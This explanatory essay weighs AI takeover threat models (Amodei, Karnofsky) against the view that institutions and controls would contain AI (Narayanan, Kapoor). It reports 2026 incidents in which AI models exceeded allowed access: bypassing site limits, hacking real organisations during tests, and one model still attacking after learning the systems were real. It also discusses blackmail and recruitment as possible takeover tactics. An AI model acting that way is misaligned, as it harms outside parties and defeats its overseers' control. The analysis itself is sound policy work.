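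Amodei pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one a human takes. That would be enough to assign a watcher to each person in a hypothetical country of 50 million people. He thinks such a system would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Lacking a body would not rule this out, because the system could use existing robots, design new ones or work through people it had never met.

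Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely an AI is to choose this. He rejects the idea that training inevitably makes an AI seek power, because in his experience models do not pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. His more modest concern is that training produces many strange behaviours, some of which could be both persistent and destructive as models become more capable.

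All of these arguments are about seizing control, and spying is only one possible tool for that. Karnofsky lists blackmail among the ways an AI might recruit people, and suggests that threats could win the cooperation of political leaders or the heads of AI companies. That would take surveillance of a few people. An AI could harm everyone without listening to ordinary people's phones, so someone could fully accept these arguments and still not expect mass surveillance.

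### The case that institutions would stop it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what it can change in the world. A highly capable system with no access to a bank, a laboratory or a weapon has little power. They argue that people became powerful by using tools and can use AI as another tool.

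On this view, institutions can stop a capable model from gaining power even if nobody can be sure what its goals are. Audits and monitoring can catch bad behaviour, and automatic cut-offs can limit the damage. Least privilege gives each program only the access its task requires, as phone sandboxes already do. A household could apply the same rule by letting an AI assistant read the calendar but not open the front door.

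Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find problems in less important uses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan said the transformation would take decades. On society's readiness for catastrophic risks, he said, "We have work to do but we're on track". Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that "normal" was not meant to make adapting to AI sound trivial. It also applies their main recommendation, resilience, to harms that build up gradually as well as to catastrophes.

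AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that adoption will be slow and the claim that control is enough without alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want). Competition could also weaken the obstacles. In the AI 2027 scenario, as dkalish describes it in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the United States and China set up special zones free of some of the rules that would otherwise slow AI down.

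Mali's surveillance platform went into use in 2026, and no institution there is known to have stopped it. This does not fit neatly with the view that AI is adopted slowly in dangerous settings. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people chose to build the platform and that the AI did not seize anything. That is a better answer to the fear of an AI acting alone than to the fear of a government using one.

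### How far skill replaces physical means

Both camps agree that AI can be highly skilled. They disagree about how much else a skilled actor needs.

AI now does much of the skilled work of finding software flaws, reading stolen files and compiling dossiers, but it has not replaced the aircraft over Gaza or the guards in Xinjiang.

An AI with money could in principle hire people online to do physical work. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse linked to Ukraine, after Russia's Wagner group recruited their ringleader online. But British police caught the men, and every new recruit is another person who might talk. If each of 1,000 recruits had an independent 1 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that none did would be about 0.004 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). An informer might not know that the employer was an AI, so police could break up one group without finding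 out who was behind it.

An AI that controlled robots and weapons would have less need for human recruits. Karnofsky expects people to connect AI systems to large numbers of both, because this will be profitable or militarily useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems will have to prove themselves before people do this. They therefore disagree with Karnofsky partly about what people will do. If a government gave one AI system control of its drones, Karnofsky's case would be much stronger.

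### What AI systems have done on their own

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

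OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The incident did not involve surveillance of individuals. OpenAI describes its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

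Other incidents that year were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Claude kept to its assigned exercises and did not try to hide its actions or work with other AI agents. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked them.

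The UK's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 go beyond the limits of a different hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

These incidents support Amodei's claim that models are hard to predict and control. They are weak evidence that an AI would have plans of its own, because in the four cases Anthropic examined, the model was still trying to finish the exercise it was given. But an AI with access to people's cameras could still do harm by invading their privacy while pursuing a badly worded task, even if it was not seeking power.

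### How quickly defenders notice

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people noticing trouble early. Discovery times varied widely in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and it reached staff three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic did not find one of its four incidents, which happened in January, until August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The same newspaper reports that two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

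The difference would matter a great deal in a fast attack. The attacker in the earlier example, who infects a million phones an hour, would reach 300,000 phones in 18 minutes but would need about seven months to reach 5 billion. People would notice an attack on that scale much sooner than a single test that went wrong, but even the visible attack on Optimizely's scripts lasted more than 16 hours.

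AI companies can also monitor only what runs on their own systems, which leaves out open-weight models on private computers.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any takeover attempt but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. In 2026, at least, small warnings did produce a response, though they came from incidents that AI companies chose to make public. OpenAI stopped work on its best models for 11 days, and the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).
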